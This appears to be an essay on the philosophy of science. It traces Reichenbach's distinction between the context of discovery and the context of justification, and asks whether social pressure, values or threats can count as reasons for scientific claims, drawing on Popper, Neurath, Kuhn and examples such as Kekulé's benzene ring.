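# The context of discovery, the context of justification, and the place of social pressure in science

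## Two questions to ask of a scientific claim

Philosophers of science distinguish the question of how people came to believe a scientific claim (the "context of discovery") from the question of whether there is good reason to believe it (the "context of justification"). Hans Reichenbach, a philosopher whom the Nazis had driven out of Germany, introduced the two terms in 1938. Philosophers have argued over the distinction ever since, partly because it bears on how far colleagues, funders, governments and activists may properly influence research.

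A historian asked how people came to accept Albert Einstein's theory of relativity would answer with a story. Einstein was preoccupied with trains and simultaneity, an interest that Aufrecht (2010), in *Values in Science*, links to the scientific questions of the day. Years of mathematical work followed. In November 1919, British astronomers announced that starlight had bent near the eclipsed sun as Einstein had predicted. Newspapers then made him famous, and physicists taught the theory to their students.

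A physicist would answer the question "is it justified?" with measurements and calculations. Einstein's equations account for 43 seconds of arc per century in the turning of Mercury's orbit that Newtonian astronomers could not explain. They also imply that light grazing the sun bends by about 1.75 seconds of arc, twice the Newtonian figure, and observers have confirmed the larger figure. The trains are not part of this answer. The eclipse photographs belong to both answers, because they changed people's minds and are also evidence.

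A hypothesis is a claim put forward for testing. Evidence is any observation or measurement that bears on whether a claim is true. Justification is the support that evidence and argument give to a claim. A claim can be justified without being true, as with Newton's theory of gravitation, which had strong justification for two centuries and turned out to be inexact. A lucky guess, on the other hand, may be true with no justification at all. The context of discovery is the actual psychological and social process by which people came to think of a claim, develop it or accept it. The context of justification is the evidence and argument for the claim, considered as reasons to accept it.

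The word "discovery" is misleading here because it suggests only the moment when an idea arrives. Leplin (1987), in *The Bearing of Discovery on Justification*, points out that descriptions of how scientists evaluate ideas also belong to the context of discovery. For example, a report that most physicists found the eclipse results convincing belongs there because it describes physicists.

### The distinction before 1934

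Immanuel Kant took a similar pair of questions from the law courts. Lawyers of the time separated the question of fact (*quid facti*), such as how a family came to occupy a piece of land, from the question of right (*quid juris*), such as whether the family has a title to it. Woleński (2022), in *A Commentary on Kant's Introduction of the Concept of Transcendental Deduction*, traces Kant's use of the word "deduction" to documents that parties to such disputes, mostly territorial ones, wrote in the Holy Roman Empire to defend their claims. Kant asked the question of right about concepts. People use the concepts of fortune and fate with little objection until someone asks what entitles them to do so. An account of how a person acquired a concept from experience explains only where the concept came from. Kant was not proposing a theory of scientific testing, and Woleński allows that the legal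 comparison may have been only a convenient device. Karl Popper quoted the two Latin terms in 1934 when distinguishing the psychology of research from its logic.

William Whewell, who coined the word "scientist", came much closer to the practice of research. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery* divides his account of 1840 into a happy thought, the "colligation" of facts, and verification. The happy thought is a flash of insight, and nobody can write rules for it. Colligation binds facts together under a conception that the facts alone did not supply. Whewell's favourite case was Johannes Kepler's work on Mars. The astronomer Tycho Brahe had already recorded the planet's positions, and Kepler contributed the idea that they lie on an ellipse. Whewell compares the facts to pearls that will not hang together until someone provides the string, in *The Philosophy of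 the Inductive Sciences, Founded upon Their History*. To be verified, the hypothesis must fit the known facts and predict new ones. Ideally, it should also explain facts of a different kind from those that suggested it, which Whewell called consilience.

Whewell distinguished inventing a hypothesis from proving it, but he thought that how it was invented mattered to the proof. In an 1831 review of a book by the astronomer John Herschel, he denied that testing could verify a hypothesis at all unless its author had reached it by induction from facts. Later philosophers have often read him as an early champion of the view that any guess will do if it passes its tests. His writing gives this reading some support, since he described discoveries as "happy Guesses" and recounted how Kepler calculated the results of nineteen hypotheses about Mars before reaching the ellipse. But the Stanford Encyclopedia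 of Philosophy's *William Whewell* makes a good case against it. In Whewell's day, a "guess" or "conjecture" could mean a conclusion that still awaited confirmation, and Whewell held that scientists choose among candidate ideas by inference, even if calling up the candidates involves some conjecture.

Aufrecht recounts a history by the philosopher Larry Laudan, in which Francis Bacon, René Descartes and Isaac Newton were "generators", who held that a theory should be accepted when its author derives it properly from observation. Their opponents, the "consequentialists", judged a theory by comparing its consequences with what people observe. A claim's justification can be independent of its origin only if the consequentialists are right, because generators held that proper derivation is what justifies a claim. Laudan's contrast is probably too neat. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of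 Philosophy, later historians have found consequentialist ideas throughout the eighteenth century, and have found that the early generators claimed less certainty for their methods than Laudan supposed.

In works of 1879 and 1884, the German logician Gottlob Frege insisted on separating logic from psychology. People arrive at the truths of arithmetic in different ways. One child may learn that seven and five make twelve by counting pebbles, another by reciting a table. The proof is the same for both children and does not depend on how they learned it. George (2012) applies this "Fregean" point of view to science generally, distinguishing an inquiry into how scientists ought to evaluate theories from a record of how they do.

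### Four meanings of one distinction

By the late twentieth century, philosophers were using Reichenbach's phrases in so many ways that Paul Hoyningen-Huene, a German philosopher of science, catalogued them. Aufrecht finds seven versions in his 1987 paper, and Campos (2015), in *Neurath on context of discovery vs context of justification*, reduces these to five. Four meanings account for most of the disagreements.

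Discovery and justification seldom happen one after the other in research, although some philosophers have used the terms to mean two successive periods. Kepler tested hypotheses while inventing them, and each failure shaped his next attempt.

Others have used the distinction to separate two kinds of process, a creative leap that follows no rules and a strictly logical check. Critics have challenged both parts of this version. Scientists often have reasons for proposing one hypothesis before another, so invention is not purely a creative leap. The check is not purely logical either. Otto Neurath, a member of the Vienna Circle of philosophers, stressed that logic and the available evidence may leave more than one theory open, which philosophers call underdetermination. Scientists must then choose, and Neurath observed that they often follow the traditions of the group they work in.

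A third use of the phrases assigns discovery to historians, psychologists and sociologists, and justification to philosophers. This version had the largest practical effect. Howard (2006), in *Lost Wanderers in the Forest of Knowledge*, describes the distinction as a central dogma that legitimated the philosophy of science as a purely formal enterprise. Schickore and Steinle (2006), in *Revisiting discovery and justification*, say it led philosophers to marginalise studies of experiment and the history and sociology of science for a long time. A difference between two questions does not justify this division of labour, since a philosopher may need to know some history to judge whether an experiment was sound.

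In the remaining meaning, which Hoyningen-Huene (2006) defends in *Context of discovery versus context of justification and Thomas Kuhn*, the two contexts are perspectives on one episode. As Aufrecht (2018) explains in *On the Fall of Reichenbach's Contexts*, this "lean" version contrasts the descriptive question of what happened with the normative question of whether a claim meets the standards for knowledge. For example, a historian studying the 1919 London meeting where astronomers announced their eclipse results might ask who spoke and what won the audience over, while a critic might ask whether the photographs were clear enough to support the announcement.

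Most objections to the other versions of the distinction do not apply to this lean one, because it commits its defenders to so little. They need not hold that discovery comes first, that it is irrational, or that any subject belongs only to certain university departments, and they can disagree about the standards of justification. Thomas Kuhn, the American historian whose *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) did most to discredit the distinction, argued that it does not fit observations of scientific life. George replies that such observations could not persuade anyone who held the distinction in its normative sense, since how scientists behave does not settle how they should behave. Hoyningen-Huene likewise concludes that Kuhn rejected the contrast between empirical and logical factors but not the lean distinction.

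The lean version is also useful for checking arguments. Campos infers from Neurath's remarks that even cultural and political values can be valid means of justifying a scientific claim. But in the passage Campos quotes, Neurath writes only that tradition often determines which theory scientists choose. This describes their choice, and a further argument is needed to show that tradition gives them a good reason for it.

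Aufrecht argues that the lean version does not match what Reichenbach meant in 1938, so it revises his distinction. It also leaves open the hardest question, whether a claim's history can affect its justification. Two questions can be different even when the answer to one is relevant to the other. "How old is this bridge?" and "Is it safe?" are different questions, but an engineer will want to know the bridge's age before judging its safety. Anyone who holds that a claim's history never affects its justification needs an argument beyond the distinction itself.

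### Social pressure, values and reasons

According to Aufrecht, one of the main uses of the distinction today is to keep values out of scientific justification. Social pressure raises a related problem. It is the rewards or penalties that other people attach to studying, stating or accepting a conclusion. It is outside pressure when those people do not belong to the research community.

A value is something a scientist cares about. Epistemic values are qualities that people treat as reasons to accept a theory as knowledge, such as accuracy, scope and consistency. Non-epistemic values are moral, political, economic or social goods, such as public health or profit. Values differ from social pressure, which requires other people who can reward or punish the scientist. A physicist who prefers simple theories, or hopes that physics will serve peace, still does so when nobody is watching.

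A reason bears on whether a claim is true. In the 1930s some German physicists campaigned against relativity as "Jewish physics", with the backing of the new Nazi regime. Their campaign made the theory risky to teach, but it did not change the evidence for it, such as the orbit of Mercury. By contrast, an objection that the eclipse photographs were too blurred to settle the matter would have been a reason, and it would have carried the same weight from a critic with no power over anyone's career.

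Pressure and reasons often come together. A referee who advises a journal to reject a paper because the experiment lacked a control group gives the author a reason and also deprives the author of a publication. Pressure can also favour a well-supported conclusion, so calling something pressure does not by itself condemn it. A student who denies relativity in an examination today will lose marks, and the evidence for relativity is excellent.

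Social pressure on scientists takes several forms. Colleagues reward conformity with esteem and punish dissent with ridicule or exclusion. Universities and journals control jobs, promotions and publication, and researchers learn which results earn them. Funders pay for some projects and not for others. Governments can command or forbid, and can enforce their orders with dismissal or prison. Activists can petition, protest, boycott or praise. Pressure from colleagues comes from inside the profession, while pressure from governments and activists usually comes from outside it. Funding pressure can come from both, because scientists often sit on the panels that distribute public money.

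Each form can act at several points in the course of research.

| Point in the research | What researchers decide there | An example of pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of question | Which problem to work on | A charity pays for research on one disease only |
| Invention of hypotheses | Which explanations to propose | Colleagues mock an idea until nobody will put it forward |
| Design of tests | What to measure, and against what comparison | A manufacturer wants its drug compared with a weak rival |
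| Standard of proof | How much evidence is enough | Patients demand approval of a treatment after one small trial |
| Publication | What to report, and where | An employer holds back an unwelcome result |

Choosing a question and inventing hypotheses fit easily under discovery, and the standard of proof fits under justification. Test design and publication are harder to classify. A manufacturer that has its product tested against a weak alternative, or an employer that suppresses a result, changes the evidence others will later reason from without changing any rule of inference.

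Philosophers and sociologists disagree about whether social pressure may legitimately enter at any of these points and, if so, at which. Five positions organise the dispute:

- Philosophers who follow Reichenbach and Popper hold that pressure may prompt a hypothesis but can never support it.
- Sociologists of the "strong programme", among them Barry Barnes and David Bloor, hold that social causes help to explain all scientific belief, true and false alike.
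- Defenders of a social account of knowledge hold that criticism from other people is part of what justifies a claim, so that a community closed to criticism has weaker grounds for its conclusions.
- Philosophers concerned with inductive risk, the risk of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one, hold that the costs of error should set the standard of proof.
- Philosophers who treat pursuit, the decision to spend effort on an idea without necessarily believing it, as a stage of its own hold that practical and social considerations may guide that decision without counting as evidence.

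## The view that pressure may prompt a hypothesis but never support it

Philosophers who follow Popper and Reichenbach allow that anything may lead a person to a hypothesis, including a dream, a grudge, a grant or an order from a minister, as long as nobody counts it as a reason to accept the hypothesis.

In 1865 the German chemist August Kekulé proposed that the six carbon atoms in a molecule of benzene form a ring. Twenty-five years later he told an audience that the idea had come to him as he dozed by the fire and saw a snake seize its own tail. Other chemists accepted the ring because of the number of compounds they found, not because of the snake. If the six positions on the ring are alike, replacing any one of benzene's hydrogen atoms with chlorine should give the same compound. Replacing two should give three compounds, since the chlorine atoms can sit on neighbouring carbons, on carbons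 with one other between them, or on opposite sides of the ring. Chemists found one compound with a single chlorine atom and three with two.

### Popper on having an idea and testing it

The argument for separating Kekulé's dream of a snake from the counting of isomers that supported his benzene ring owes much to Popper's *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1959), first published in German in Vienna in 1934. Popper accepted that how a new idea occurs to someone, whether it is a musical theme, a dramatic conflict or a scientific theory, may interest psychologists, but he called the question "irrelevant to the logical analysis of scientific knowledge". A logician asks whether a statement is testable, what follows from it and whether it contradicts other statements, and can answer by examining the statement itself. For example, anyone can work out that a ring with six equivalent positions allows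 three compounds with two chlorine atoms, without knowing who proposed the ring or why.

In his account of testing, a scientist deduces conclusions from the hypothesis, checks that they do not contradict one another, asks whether any possible observation would count against the hypothesis, and compares it with rival theories before turning to experiments. None of these steps requires a premise about the motives of whoever proposed the hypothesis.

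Popper also believed that there is no logical method of having new ideas, and he quoted Einstein's remark that no logical path leads to the most general laws of physics. Critics have often attacked this belief, since scientists do sometimes reason their way to a hypothesis. But the criticism does not refute his main argument, and Popper himself noted that his arguments did not depend on this belief. If Kekulé had reached the ring by calculation instead of while dozing, chemists would still have needed to count the compounds.

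Popper and Reichenbach disagreed about whether evidence can make a hypothesis probable. Popper held that it cannot, and that no number of white swans justifies the conclusion that all swans are white. Reichenbach thought that it can, and that science consists of such probabilities. But neither counted the origin of a hypothesis as support for it.

### Reichenbach's four tasks

In *Experience and Prediction*, Reichenbach (1938) began by treating knowledge as a social fact, which people know of only through books, speeches and actions, as they do customs and political institutions. He separated relations that belong to the content of knowledge from those that do not. For example, the fact that astronomers build telescopes to watch the stars concerns the content of astronomy, but the fact that they are often musical or middle class does not. He then divided the study of the content between psychologists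 and philosophers.

Psychologists describe how scientists actually think. Reichenbach considered real thinking vague and fluctuating, with whole groups of steps missing. He saw no fault in this, but it meant that no theory of knowledge could be both logically complete and faithful to how scientists think.

Philosophers therefore begin with what Reichenbach called the descriptive task. They replace the real train of thought with a "rational reconstruction", a term he took from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. A reconstruction keeps the thinker's starting point and conclusion and, where possible, connects them with steps that a logician could defend. Under the "postulate of correspondence", it must stay tied to the actual thinking, so that the thinker can recognise in it what he or she meant. Reichenbach compared the difference between the real thinking and its reconstruction to the difference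 between how a mathematician finds a theorem and how the mathematician publishes it, and he introduced the terms "context of discovery" and "context of justification" to mark it. The comparison is only approximate, because published papers contain abbreviations, loose wording and traces of their authors' motives.

The critical task is to judge the result. Here the postulate of correspondence stops the philosopher from quietly repairing a bad argument. Suppose a chemist of the 1860s reasoned that benzene must be a ring because the counts of compounds fit a ring. In 1869 the German chemist Albert Ladenburg pointed out that six carbon atoms at the corners of a triangular prism would give the same counts. The chemist's conclusion therefore does not follow, and a faithful reconstruction leaves that gap visible to critics.

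The postulate also covers belief under pressure. Reichenbach allowed that sometimes no defensible chain of steps connects a thinker's starting point with the conclusion. A student who accepts the ring only because the professor fails anyone who doubts it is in this position. The student's belief is unjustified, even if the evidence for the ring is good.

The advisory task concerns choices that are neither true nor false, such as the choice between metres and feet. A philosopher may recommend one option and point out its advantages, but cannot demand agreement as with a proven statement.

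Most later writers have put psychology on the side of discovery and all three philosophical tasks on the side of justification. Aufrecht finds that Reichenbach's text does not support this, since he introduced the two terms while discussing the descriptive task and did not use them in his accounts of the other two. On this reading, the context of justification is the reconstruction itself, which is partly a description of what a scientist thought, and the philosopher judges it afterwards. Reichenbach's reconstructions could therefore contain mistakes, whereas Carnap's contained only justified steps, and the Hungarian philosopher Imre Lakatos told historians to leave out whatever their theory of rationality condemned. Schiemann, in *Criticizing a Difference of Contexts*, agrees that Reichenbach did not present the distinction as normative, but finds him unclear on whether scientists produce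 the context of justification when they publish or philosophers produce it later.

Aufrecht's case about the wording is persuasive, though the boundary is not sharp. Reichenbach wrote that a philosopher already performs part of the critical task when choosing which steps to include in a reconstruction. The result matters less to the dispute over pressure than it might seem, because the philosopher does not judge the snake or the professor's threat to be a good reason, whether the judging takes place inside the context of justification or just after it.

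Richardson, in *Freedom in a Scientific Society*, points out that in Reichenbach's text discovery goes on inside one person, while justification takes place in front of others. Reichenbach wrote that philosophers are occupied in "constructing" the context of justification, and Richardson takes the verb seriously. A claim can be justified to a public only once there is a public whose members speak the same language and can check what they are told. Reichenbach called this checking "control", after the German *kontrollieren*, which suggests inspecting equipment more than giving orders. His example was an engineer who sees a sudden rise of current in a vacuum tube. The engineer checks the wires and batteries, then swaps in a tube whose behaviour is familiar, and other engineers can do the same.

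Richardson admits that the evidence for the wider social reading is "more suggestive than probative". But the role of public checking is clear enough in the book, and it complicates the simple view that social influences belong to discovery and logic to justification. If justification needs people who are able to check, then a government that frightens them into silence damages it, even though its threats are not evidence for or against a hypothesis. Helen Longino and other defenders of a social account of knowledge start from a similar idea and add that critics expose assumptions that a group of like-minded scientists would miss.

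### Why a threat is not evidence

Neither Popper nor Reichenbach wrote out an argument about social pressure in particular. Their view supplies one, which in Reichenbach's language of probability runs as follows:

1. A reason to accept a claim as true is something that makes the claim more probable.
2. A threat or reward changes what people gain or lose by stating the claim, and leaves its probability where it was.
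3. A threat or reward is therefore not a reason to accept the claim as true.

Popper did not think science should aim for probable theories, but a follower of his could make the same argument in terms of tests instead of probability. A threat does not change what follows from a hypothesis or how an experiment turns out.

The premise about threats needs care, because a threat can carry information. Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of something new, shows when it does. Let H be the claim and T the fact that a ministry has threatened to dismiss anyone who denies it. Then:

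odds on H after learning T = odds on H before × P(T | H) / P(T | not-H)

The fraction is the probability that the ministry would make the threat if the claim is true, divided by the probability that it would do so if the claim is false. If the ministry would have made the threat in either case, the fraction is 1 and the odds stay the same. Suppose instead that the ministry consulted competent chemists first, and was therefore twice as likely to make the threat if the claim is true as if it is false. Someone who began with a probability of 60 per cent, or odds of 3 to 2, should then move to odds of 3 to 1, or 75 per cent. But that increase comes from what the chemists knew, and their opinion would have supported the claim just as strongly if the ministry had published it without threatening anybody.

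When a claim is about how people will behave, pressure can change the facts. If a government threatens to jail anyone who withdraws savings, the banks may be more likely to survive the week, and an economist forecasting their survival should take that threat into account. A threat made to get an optimistic forecast from the economist is not itself evidence that the banks will survive. This exception to the view that pressure never supports a hypothesis can arise in economics and sociology, but not in chemistry, because pressure on chemists does not change the shape of benzene molecules.

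A more familiar objection is that people do have reasons to give in to threats. A chemist with children to feed may have a good reason to sign a statement she thinks is false. This is consistent with the argument, because she has a reason to sign the statement, and her signing it does not make it more likely to be true.

The same reasoning protects claims made by unpopular people, because contempt for a claim's author is no more evidence against it than pressure is evidence for it. Aufrecht, drawing on later work by Howard, notes that this made the distinction useful in the 1930s against attacks on "Jewish science". If approved origins could count in a theory's favour, there would be no principled way to stop disapproved origins from counting against it. This is perhaps the best practical reason for holding the separation view, and it applies whether or not the reader trusts powerful institutions.

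### The value-free ideal

Many philosophers have extended the argument about threats to cover values. Wanting a cheap drug to work does not make it more likely to work, and neither does the fact that many lives depend on it. This reasoning underlies the value-free ideal, the norm that moral, political, economic and social values should not influence how scientists assess evidence and accept results.

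The ideal forbids only counting the goodness of a conclusion as support for it. Values may still guide other decisions about science. A charity may pay for research on malaria because malaria kills children. An ethics committee may forbid an experiment that would harm its subjects, even if nobody then learns the answer. Politicians may rely on their values when they decide what to do with a result.

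The German sociologist Max Weber had defended a similar distinction early in the twentieth century, arguing that a scholar's values may decide which questions are worth asking but not what the answers are. The dispute that followed was so bitter that, according to *Lost Wanderers in the Forest of Knowledge*, Neurath avoided the word "value" when he later took the other side.

The ideal spread in the United States after the Second World War, and Howard gives a partly political explanation. Reichenbach, in Los Angeles, and Carnap, in Chicago and later Los Angeles, trained many of the new philosophers of science, while Neurath had died in 1945 and his ally Philipp Frank was teaching physics part-time to Harvard undergraduates. A philosophy of science that kept out of politics was also safer during the anti-communist campaigns of the early Cold War. If Howard is right, political pressure helped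 to spread the norm that such pressure is no reason for a conclusion. A defender of the ideal can accept this history, because on that view the way a norm spread is not evidence for or against it.

Kuhn observed that scientists on both sides of a theoretical dispute share values such as simplicity, accuracy and explanatory power, but differ over how much weight each deserves. If so, no science is entirely free of values. This forced defenders of the ideal to be more exact. In 1982 the philosopher Ernan McMullin responded by separating epistemic values, which he thought lead toward truth, from non-epistemic ones, and allowing only epistemic values in the assessment of theories. Most philosophers now discuss the ideal in this form.

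Howard thinks McMullin's line should be discarded. He points out that Einstein, who prized simplicity as much as any physicist, gave up trying to define it near the end of his life. He adds that calling simplicity a guide to truth requires a standpoint outside all theories from which to compare them with the truth, and that the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine gave reasons to think no such standpoint exists. The difficulty over simplicity is real, but it shows at most that simplicity may not belong among the epistemic values. It gives no reason to add public health or equality to them. The appeal to Quine would be a stronger objection, but only for readers who accept his view that people can speak of truth only from within one theory or another.

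The argument about threats also does not establish the whole ideal, because it concerns only how probable a claim is, while the ideal also covers the decision to accept the claim. Accepting a claim means judging it probable enough, and philosophers concerned with inductive risk argue that this judgement must take account of the harm an error would do.

### Neurath's lost wanderers

Neurath objected to a different assumption, that logic and evidence will settle which theory to choose. He was a philosopher, economist and sociologist. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Otto Neurath*, the socialist government of Bavaria put him in charge of its Central Planning Office in 1919. After its successor, the Bavarian Soviet Republic, fell in May of that year, he lost his teaching post at Heidelberg and spent a short time in prison.

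Neurath's 1913 essay on the "lost wanderers" starts from Descartes' advice that travellers lost in a forest should choose a direction and keep to it, even if they have no reason to prefer it, because those who keep changing course may never get out. Descartes meant this for practical life and thought that in matters of theory one should wait for certainty. Neurath replied, in a passage that Campos quotes at length, that thinking needs provisional rules too. He argued that life is short and that anyone who tries to build a picture of the world from statements known to be true will have to cheat, because every statement depends on countless others.

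This last point is holism, which Neurath took from the French physicist Pierre Duhem. Scientists never test a hypothesis in isolation, so a failed prediction shows only that at least one of their assumptions is wrong. In the 1840s Uranus was departing from the orbit astronomers had calculated using Newton's theory. They kept the theory and assumed that an unknown planet was responsible, and in 1846 they found Neptune. When Mercury also departed from its predicted orbit, some astronomers searched for another unknown planet, which they called Vulcan. There is no such planet, and the error was in Newton's theory. In both cases, astronomers could not have deduced which assumption to give up from the discrepancy alone.

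Neurath later applied the same reasoning to observation reports, which he thought scientists could also revise. He famously compared scientists to sailors who must rebuild their ship on the open sea and can never put it into dry dock.

When the evidence does not decide between several theories, something else has to settle the choice. Neurath called this an "auxiliary motive", and he called the pretence that reasons had settled the choice "pseudo-rationalism". His 1913 idea was more modest than his later reputation suggests. *An Auxiliary Motive for Buridan's Ass* (Stoeltzner 2001) concludes that the auxiliary motive is ultimately a coin toss between equally rational options. Stoeltzner's companion chapter, *Otto Neurath 1913–1915*, cites the wave and particle theories of light as a case where Neurath recommended such a motive, and adds voting, instinct and analogy as other possible methods.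 Tossing a coin is unlike acting on a political preference, because people toss one when they have no preference to act on.

The political argument comes mainly from Neurath's later work. As Howard reconstructs it, scientists, above all in economics and sociology, already choose among theories that fit the evidence equally well by asking which would better serve their social and political ends. Neurath thought they should admit this and debate those ends in public, because otherwise people with power can pass off their interests as plain logic. Howard stresses that values enter only where logic and experience leave the choice open, so no one may use them to overrule the evidence.

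Neurath also acknowledged the pressures of scientific life. In 1935 he wrote that researchers abandon promising ideas because isolation wears them down, and join a larger group where they can expect to achieve more. He added that some lines of thought are "persecuted and suppressed", and that the victors are too ready to believe that closer logical study would have justified their victory. This warning fits the separation view well, because it makes sense only if a doctrine's success is distinct from its justification.

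Critics fear that if even observation reports are open to choice, people could pick the ones that suit their politics. Howard answers that the same holism prevents this, because anyone who rejects an awkward observation must change other beliefs to match and still end up with a coherent story that works. Philosophers have often cited the Lysenko affair as proof that science must be free of values. In that affair, Soviet leaders backed an agronomist's false ideas about heredity and set back Soviet genetics by more than a generation. Howard remarks that Stalin's whims were "no good substitute for peer review", and he blames the failure of scientific institutions rather than the influence of values.

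That reply defends Neurath against the charge that he would have licensed Lysenko. It also shows that his argument gives little support to the use of threats, because he asked for open debate about ends, and a geneticist who changes theories to stay out of prison has not taken part in such a debate.

### Reichenbach's answer to conventionalism

Reichenbach accepted that science contains decisions that no evidence can settle. Some are conventions, such as measuring in feet instead of metres, which changes only the numbers. He compared these to different roads to the same place. Others, which he called "volitional bifurcations", are like roads that part and never meet again. His example was the aim of science. If someone studies science only to pass the time, others may call this an odd use of the word "science", but they cannot say the person has made a false statement.

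He denied that these decisions make knowledge arbitrary. Decisions are connected, so a person who makes one freely may have no freedom over the next. He called the later ones "entailed decisions", and his main example was the choice of a geometry for physics.

A surveyor on a globe draws a triangle from the North Pole to two points on the equator a quarter of the way round from each other. Its three right angles add up to 270 degrees, not the 180 that Euclid's geometry requires. The surveyor can conclude that the surface is curved, or can go on calling it flat by saying that every measuring rod stretches or shrinks as it travels. Physicists face the same choice about space. They may keep Euclid's geometry whatever their instruments show, but they may then have to accept breaks in the chain of cause and effect, as well as what Reichenbach called "universal forces", which distort all bodies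 to the same extent and so can't be detected by comparing one body with another. If they decide that there are no such forces, measurement settles the geometry.

People are free to choose, then, but logic and the laws of nature determine what else each choice commits them to. A philosopher can list these commitments without recommending any choice. Reichenbach compared such a list to a signpost that leaves the route to "the wanderer in the forest of knowledge". He expected it to end many quarrels, because almost everyone shares a few basic decisions, such as that science should help people to foresee the future, and these often entail an answer to the question in dispute.

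Howard argues that Reichenbach aimed the distinction between the contexts at Neurath. His main clue is Reichenbach's image of the wanderer, which recalls the title of Neurath's 1913 essay and comes just before a complaint that conventionalists exaggerate the part decisions play in knowledge. On Howard's account, Reichenbach wanted to place questions about political values in theory choice outside philosophy. Reichenbach did not name Neurath, but Howard thinks Reichenbach's former colleagues in Vienna and Berlin would have found the target obvious.

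There is evidence against this interpretation as well as for it. The only conventionalist Reichenbach named in the passage was the French mathematician Henri Poincaré, and Reichenbach said he separated the contexts to keep the theory of knowledge apart from psychology. The wanderer appears in the account of the advisory task. If Aufrecht is right that this task falls outside both contexts, the passage that best fits Howard's thesis is not about the distinction, although Aufrecht accepts the thesis. Richardson also places Reichenbach and Neurath closer together than Howard does, since both thought decisions were necessary in science and both wanted claims that other people could check. It seems likely that Reichenbach had Neurath in mind when he wrote about wanderers, but it is less certain that the distinction itself was aimed at Neurath.

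Reichenbach's answer works better for geometry than for Neurath's own subjects. Howard explains that Reichenbach regarded two theories with the same observable consequences as one theory in two languages, which leaves nothing substantive for values to decide. This is plausible for the two surveyors, who will agree about every measurement. But two economists' theories may fit the same unemployment figures equally well while one implies that a public works programme would create jobs and the other that it would not. These theories have different observable consequences, and nobody has yet seen which come true.

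### Evidence that is not yet in

Philosophers call this situation transient, or temporary, underdetermination. Kekulé's ring and Ladenburg's prism were an example for a time, since both gave the right number of compounds. Later chemical work counted against the prism, and in 1929 the crystallographer Kathleen Lonsdale used X-rays to show that the carbon atoms form a flat ring. Temporary underdetermination is easier to find than the permanent kind, in which no possible evidence would separate two theories, and more useful to critics of the value-free ideal. They argue that scientists often have to choose before the evidence is sufficient, that something other than evidence must then decide the choice, and that social values can legitimately do so.

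The obvious reply is that scientists can wait. A chemist in 1870 could say that benzene might be a ring or a prism and go back to the laboratory. A person may also work on one of two theories, or act on it, without believing it. Howard himself writes that acting on a theory "need entail nothing about one's having accepted" it as true. He offers this as a reason to draw finer distinctions among scientists' attitudes, but it also helps the other side, which can let values govern action but not belief.

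Kristen Intemann, in *Feminism, Underdetermination, and Values in Science* (2005), found a further weakness in the critics' argument. The fact that evidence and logic leave a gap does not show that political values may fill it. Intemann was sympathetic to the conclusion and proposed that its defenders look for a different argument. Her objection seems right, because a coin toss could also fill the gap, as Neurath saw in 1913, and nobody thinks the result of a toss is a reason to believe a theory.

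Waiting for decisive evidence is harder for people who must act. Suppose a health agency has to set a limit for a chemical that causes cancer in rats at high doses. On one theory small doses are harmless, and on another every dose adds some risk. The experiments that would decide between them will take ten years, and workers are breathing the chemical now. A defender of the separation view will advise the agency to set a strict limit as a safety decision, because cancer is terrible, and to report that the evidence about small doses leaves both theories open.

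Justin Biddle, who surveyed the debate in 2013, observed that such replies depend on strictly separating what scientists judge to be true from what they judge it wise to do. The separation looks workable in the agency's case as long as its scientists can report their uncertainty in full. It is harder to maintain when they must decide during the research whether an unclear slide shows a tumour, because the data in the final report will depend on that decision.

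## The view that social causes explain all scientific belief

Neurath had asked what settles the choice of a theory when logic and evidence do not. Kuhn revived the question in 1962. In the 1970s a group of sociologists, several of them at the University of Edinburgh, went well beyond Kuhn's answer and argued that social causes help to explain every scientific belief, including true and well-supported ones.

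### Kuhn on choosing between theories

In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Kuhn wrote that proof cannot settle whether to abandon an established theory for a new rival, and that resisting the rival for a lifetime does not violate scientific standards. Critics complained that this made theory choice "a matter of mob psychology". Kuhn replied in *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice* (1977) that he accepted the usual standards for a good theory. Its consequences should agree with observation, and it should be consistent with itself and with other accepted theories. It should have broad scope, explaining more than its author designed it to explain. It should also be simple, bringing order to facts that would otherwise seem unconnected, and fruitful, leading scientists to new findings.

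Scientists can share all five standards and still disagree, because each is imprecise and they often conflict. Copernicus's sun-centred system was no more accurate than Ptolemy's earth-centred one until Kepler revised it, more than sixty years after Copernicus's death. Consistency favoured Ptolemy, because the physics of the day relied on a stationary earth to explain how stones fall and how water pumps work. Simplicity was ambiguous, because calculating a planet's position took about as much work in either system, but Copernicus needed only one circle per planet to explain the broad pattern of its motion, while Ptolemy needed two. Even accuracy can favour both sides. In the eighteenth century, the new oxygen theory accounted for weight changes in chemical reactions, while the older theory, that burning things release a substance called phlogiston, explained why metals resemble one another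 more than their ores do.

Kuhn concluded that the standards for choosing between theories work as values, which guide the choice without dictating it. Scientists weigh them differently because of their training, experience and temperament, and sometimes because of ideas from outside science. One of his examples was the Neoplatonism that helped draw Kepler to Copernicus's theory.

A follower of Reichenbach might assign all such influences to the context of discovery. Kuhn thought this reply relied on a misleading picture of justification, which philosophers had taken from textbooks. In 1851 the French physicist Léon Foucault hung a long pendulum in Paris, and the slow turning of its swing showed that the earth rotates. Textbooks present the pendulum as a reason to accept Copernicus, but by 1851 no astronomer needed persuading. A philosopher who reconstructs the choice from such experiments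 makes it look easier than it was for the people who made it. This is a fair complaint about much philosophy of the time, but it does not apply to Reichenbach's own postulate of correspondence, which ties a reconstruction to what the scientist actually thought.

Kuhn kept the lean distinction between discovery and justification. García and Ilcic (2025), in *The good old discovery-justification distinction*, quote his 1962 remark that such distinctions, "appropriately recast", still "have something important to tell us". Kuhn denied three claims that, as they report, Hoyningen-Huene finds bundled with the distinction: that discovery and justification are successive phases, that discovery has no structure for logicians to study, and that logic is all anyone needs to understand justification. His five values are themselves standards for judging theories. Many philosophers missed that he had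 kept the lean distinction and, according to Hoyningen-Huene, concluded in the 1960s and 1970s that he was too poorly educated in philosophy to understand what he was attacking.

In lectures he gave in 1984, Kuhn criticised the theory of justification that he thought lay behind the distinction between discovery and justification. On that theory, a lone inquirer starts from secure foundations and follows rules that compel assent. Kuhn replaced this inquirer with a community whose members compare rival theories.

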